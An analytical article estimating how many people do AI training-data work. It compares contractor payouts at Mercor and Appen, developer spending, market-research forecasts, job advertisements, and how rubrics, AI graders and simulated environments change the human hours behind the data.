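In August 2026, Mercor was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star. This fits the revenue figures. If contractors received 60 to 70 per cent of revenue, Mercor would have paid them $3.3 million to $3.8 million a day in June and $4.9 million to $5.8 million a day in October.

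Sacra puts contractors' average pay at more than $85 an hour. If Mercor pays out $4 million every day of the year, its full-time equivalents are:

($4 million × 365) / ($85 × 2,000) ≈ 8,600

This number is much smaller than Mercor's headcounts because most contractors work part-time or for short periods. About 30,000 people work in a given week, and Sacra reports that Mercor has hired more than 100,000 so far.

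Mercor's headcount was also about 30,000 when it was paying out $2 million a day. If average pay was $85 an hour then too, the amount of work has since doubled, from 4,300 full-time jobs to 8,600. But if average pay was closer to the $45 in Katya's advertisement, the earlier payments already covered about 8,100 full-time jobs, and most of the increase in payments since then went to higher hourly rates. Without a reliable history of hourly pay, an outsider can't tell which happened.

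Spending figures are better for identifying headcounts that can't be right. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, writes of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train AI models. If Mercor divided $4 million a day among five million people, each would get 80 cents, enough for 34 seconds of work at $85 an hour, so most of them can't be earning regularly.

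The share of revenue that goes to workers also changes over time. Mercor's gross margin, the part of revenue left after direct costs, rose from about 27 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, adds that Mercor expects 46 per cent in 2027 and 56 per cent in 2030. If contractors' pay is the only direct cost, their share of revenue would fall from 73 per cent in 2025 to 44 per cent in 2030. The same revenue would then pay for 40 per cent less work at unchanged hourly rates.

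For some vendors, the share of revenue that pays for data work is close to zero. *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026) describes a company that sells AI developers real business records for training agents. Employees created those records while doing their ordinary jobs, so almost none of the $100 million run rate pays for data work.

Company accounts can remove some of the guesswork. Appen reported spending $54.3 million on crowd services in the first half of 2026, so the workers' share of its revenue doesn't have to be estimated. If all of that money went to workers at $14 an hour, the rate TELUS Digital advertises for rating search results, it paid for about 3,900 full-time jobs over the six months. At $3.30 an hour, the International Labour Organization's average for data workers on platforms, it paid for about 16,500. The estimate still varies fourfold depending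 on the hourly pay assumed.

### What AI developers spend

Measuring what clients spend avoids counting subcontractors twice. But *Feeding the machine* found "no good statistics" on this spending, only rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that AI developers would spend more than $10 billion on data in 2025. About five companies accounted for the vast majority. Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, cites a TIME investigation that put spending at roughly $1 billion a year for each major developer.

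Anthropic's finances provide a rough check on the $10 billion estimate. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company's expenses were $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion for computing power. That left $2.9 billion for everything else, including staff, offices and data. Anthropic could have spent $1 billion of that on data. But if five companies accounted for 80 per cent of the spending in a $10 billion market, they spent an average of $1.6 billion each, more than half of what Anthropic had left. Either other developers spent much more than Anthropic, or the $10 billion estimate is too high.

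The known vendor revenues also fall well short of $10 billion. Mercor's $361 million, Scale's forecast of $2 billion and $1 billion for Surge (its 2024 level) add up to less than $3.4 billion. Surge may have grown a lot, and developers also buy from dozens of smaller vendors, but this extra revenue would have had to be almost twice the total for these three to close the gap. The insiders may also have included money that pays for little data work, such as purchases of existing datasets.

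Counting only American developers' spending leaves out part of the market. The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

AI developers know what they pay their suppliers, but they may not have a ready total for data work. OpenAI has a central data team, but at some other developers individual teams or researchers sign their own contracts with data companies, according to The Information. An accountant there would have to sort many small contracts by whether they paid for human work, software or both.

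Developers' forecasts are even less certain. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast, apparently from 2024, that OpenAI's annual spending on training data would fall from $500 million to $200 million by the end of the decade. If TIME's later figure of $1 billion per developer is right for OpenAI, its spending rose instead.

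### Market forecasts that can't be checked

Market research companies publish much more precise figures. According to Lu, Grand View Research valued the market for data collection and labelling at $3.77 billion in 2024 and expects it to reach $17.1 billion by 2030, growing by 28.4 per cent a year. Slator's *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market* puts the "Data-for-AI" market at $9.3 billion in 2026 and about $21.5 billion in 2031, growing by 18 per cent a year.

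At Grand View's growth rate, its market would be worth about $6.2 billion in 2026, so Slator's estimate for that year is 50 per cent higher. By 2030, Slator's market would be worth about $18 billion, close to Grand View's $17.1 billion. The forecasts converge only because Grand View predicts faster growth from a smaller base, so their agreement isn't much evidence that either is right.

The companies also measure different things. Slator counts clients' spending on outside suppliers, including for datasets, specialised platforms and managed services. Mordor Intelligence, which Lu also cites, estimates that outside suppliers do 69 per cent of data labelling, so its market must include labelling done in-house. A total may therefore include a software subscription that involves no labelling, or leave out a developer's own staff who label data.

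Insiders estimate that AI developers alone spent more than $10 billion in 2025, about twice what Grand View's figures imply for the entire market that year. Explaining the gap would require knowing how much revenue each research company attributed to vendors such as Surge, and whether it excluded payments between vendors. The headline totals don't include these details, and nobody can check the assumptions against published accounts because Surge and Mercor are private companies.

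Even a perfect market total would be a poor guide to the number of workers, because hourly pay varies so widely. If 60 per cent of Slator's $9.3 billion total went to workers, it would pay for about 33,000 full-time jobs at $85 an hour, or about 845,000 at $3.30 an hour.

### Counting requests for work

Another approach is to count clients' requests for work. The Online Labour Index, which Oxford researchers developed, tracks the projects that clients post on online freelancing platforms. Oxford Internet Institute's *How big is the online labour workforce?*, written around 2021, cites the index as evidence that demand for online freelancing had grown by 11 per cent a year over the previous five years. It also concludes that the number of registered accounts had grown substantially since 2015, but completed work had grown much less. An index of posted projects is therefore a useful check on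 registration totals.

An index of projects posted on freelancing sites misses most managed and contracted work. It can count an image-labelling project that a start-up posts on one of these sites. But if a carmaker signs a contract with Scale, Scale distributes the tasks on its own platform and no public project appears. If clients moved from freelancing sites to vendors, the index could fall while the amount of work stayed the same. The index also covers all kinds of freelancing, and one posted project may take an hour or six months.

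Job advertisements reveal more about contractors, because companies such as Mercor recruit in public. PYMNTS reports that data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States. This suggests the work is spreading, but the list ranks jobs by growth rate rather than size. An occupation that grows from 1,000 people to 3,000 would rank above one that grows from a million to two million.

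The number of job advertisements is hard to convert into a number of jobs. Crossing Hurdles advertised the work that Katya later did for Mercor. If Mercor had advertised it too, a researcher might have counted two jobs. Other jobs are filled without an advertisement, as when an outsourcing firm moves its telephone staff to labelling, so advertisements are least useful for measuring work inside those firms. They are most useful for spotting changes in the skills vendors ask for and the pay they offer.

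### How automation changes the hours behind the data

Researchers can't estimate the number of workers from the amount of data, because the time needed for each image or chatbot rating varies. Software can do some of the outlining in an image, and the finished image doesn't show how much a person did.

Rubrics, or grading criteria, change the ratio even more. People who write them told The Verge that one can take 10 hours or more, and people in the industry said that AI developers order tens to hundreds of thousands for one training run. At 10 hours each, 100,000 rubrics take a million hours, or a year of full-time work for 500 people, not counting those who check the rubrics.

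An AI grader can then reuse the rubrics. If it scores 1,000 answers with each one, the million hours of human work produce 100 million scores, or one for every 36 seconds of work. If people scored the answers themselves at ten minutes each, they would need 16.7 million hours, or more than 8,300 full-time jobs for a year. A developer would probably never have paid for so many human ratings, so this doesn't mean the grader has replaced 8,300 people.

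Better AI can also make each item take longer, as it seems to have done for the linguist who went from three or four rubrics a week to one at most. If he worked the same hours, each rubric took at least three times as long. Pay per rubric would have to rise just as much to keep his hourly earnings the same, so a developer could spend more and get less data without hiring anyone new.

Developers are also buying reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises using copies of business software. Some researchers think these environments could replace human feedback in certain cases, according to 茄子. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. As with a rubric, people build an environment once, and a model can then practise in it any number of times.

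Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. This is weak evidence that AI is replacing data workers, because the contractors who produce the data aren't employees. Mercor has just over 400 full-time employees, according to Sacra.

Whether automation reduces total human work depends on how much more data developers buy as each item takes less time. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told The Verge that if AI developers are right about where the technology is going, models should need less human data as they improve. According to *Feeding the machine*, however, the opposite seemed to be happening in 2025, with developers spending more than ever. Edwin Chen, Surge's chief executive, who profits from that spending, said that new kinds of data add to demand for the old ones. But higher spending doesn't prove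 that people are working more hours, because some of it pays for higher hourly rates and some for simulated software and company records that need little new labelling.
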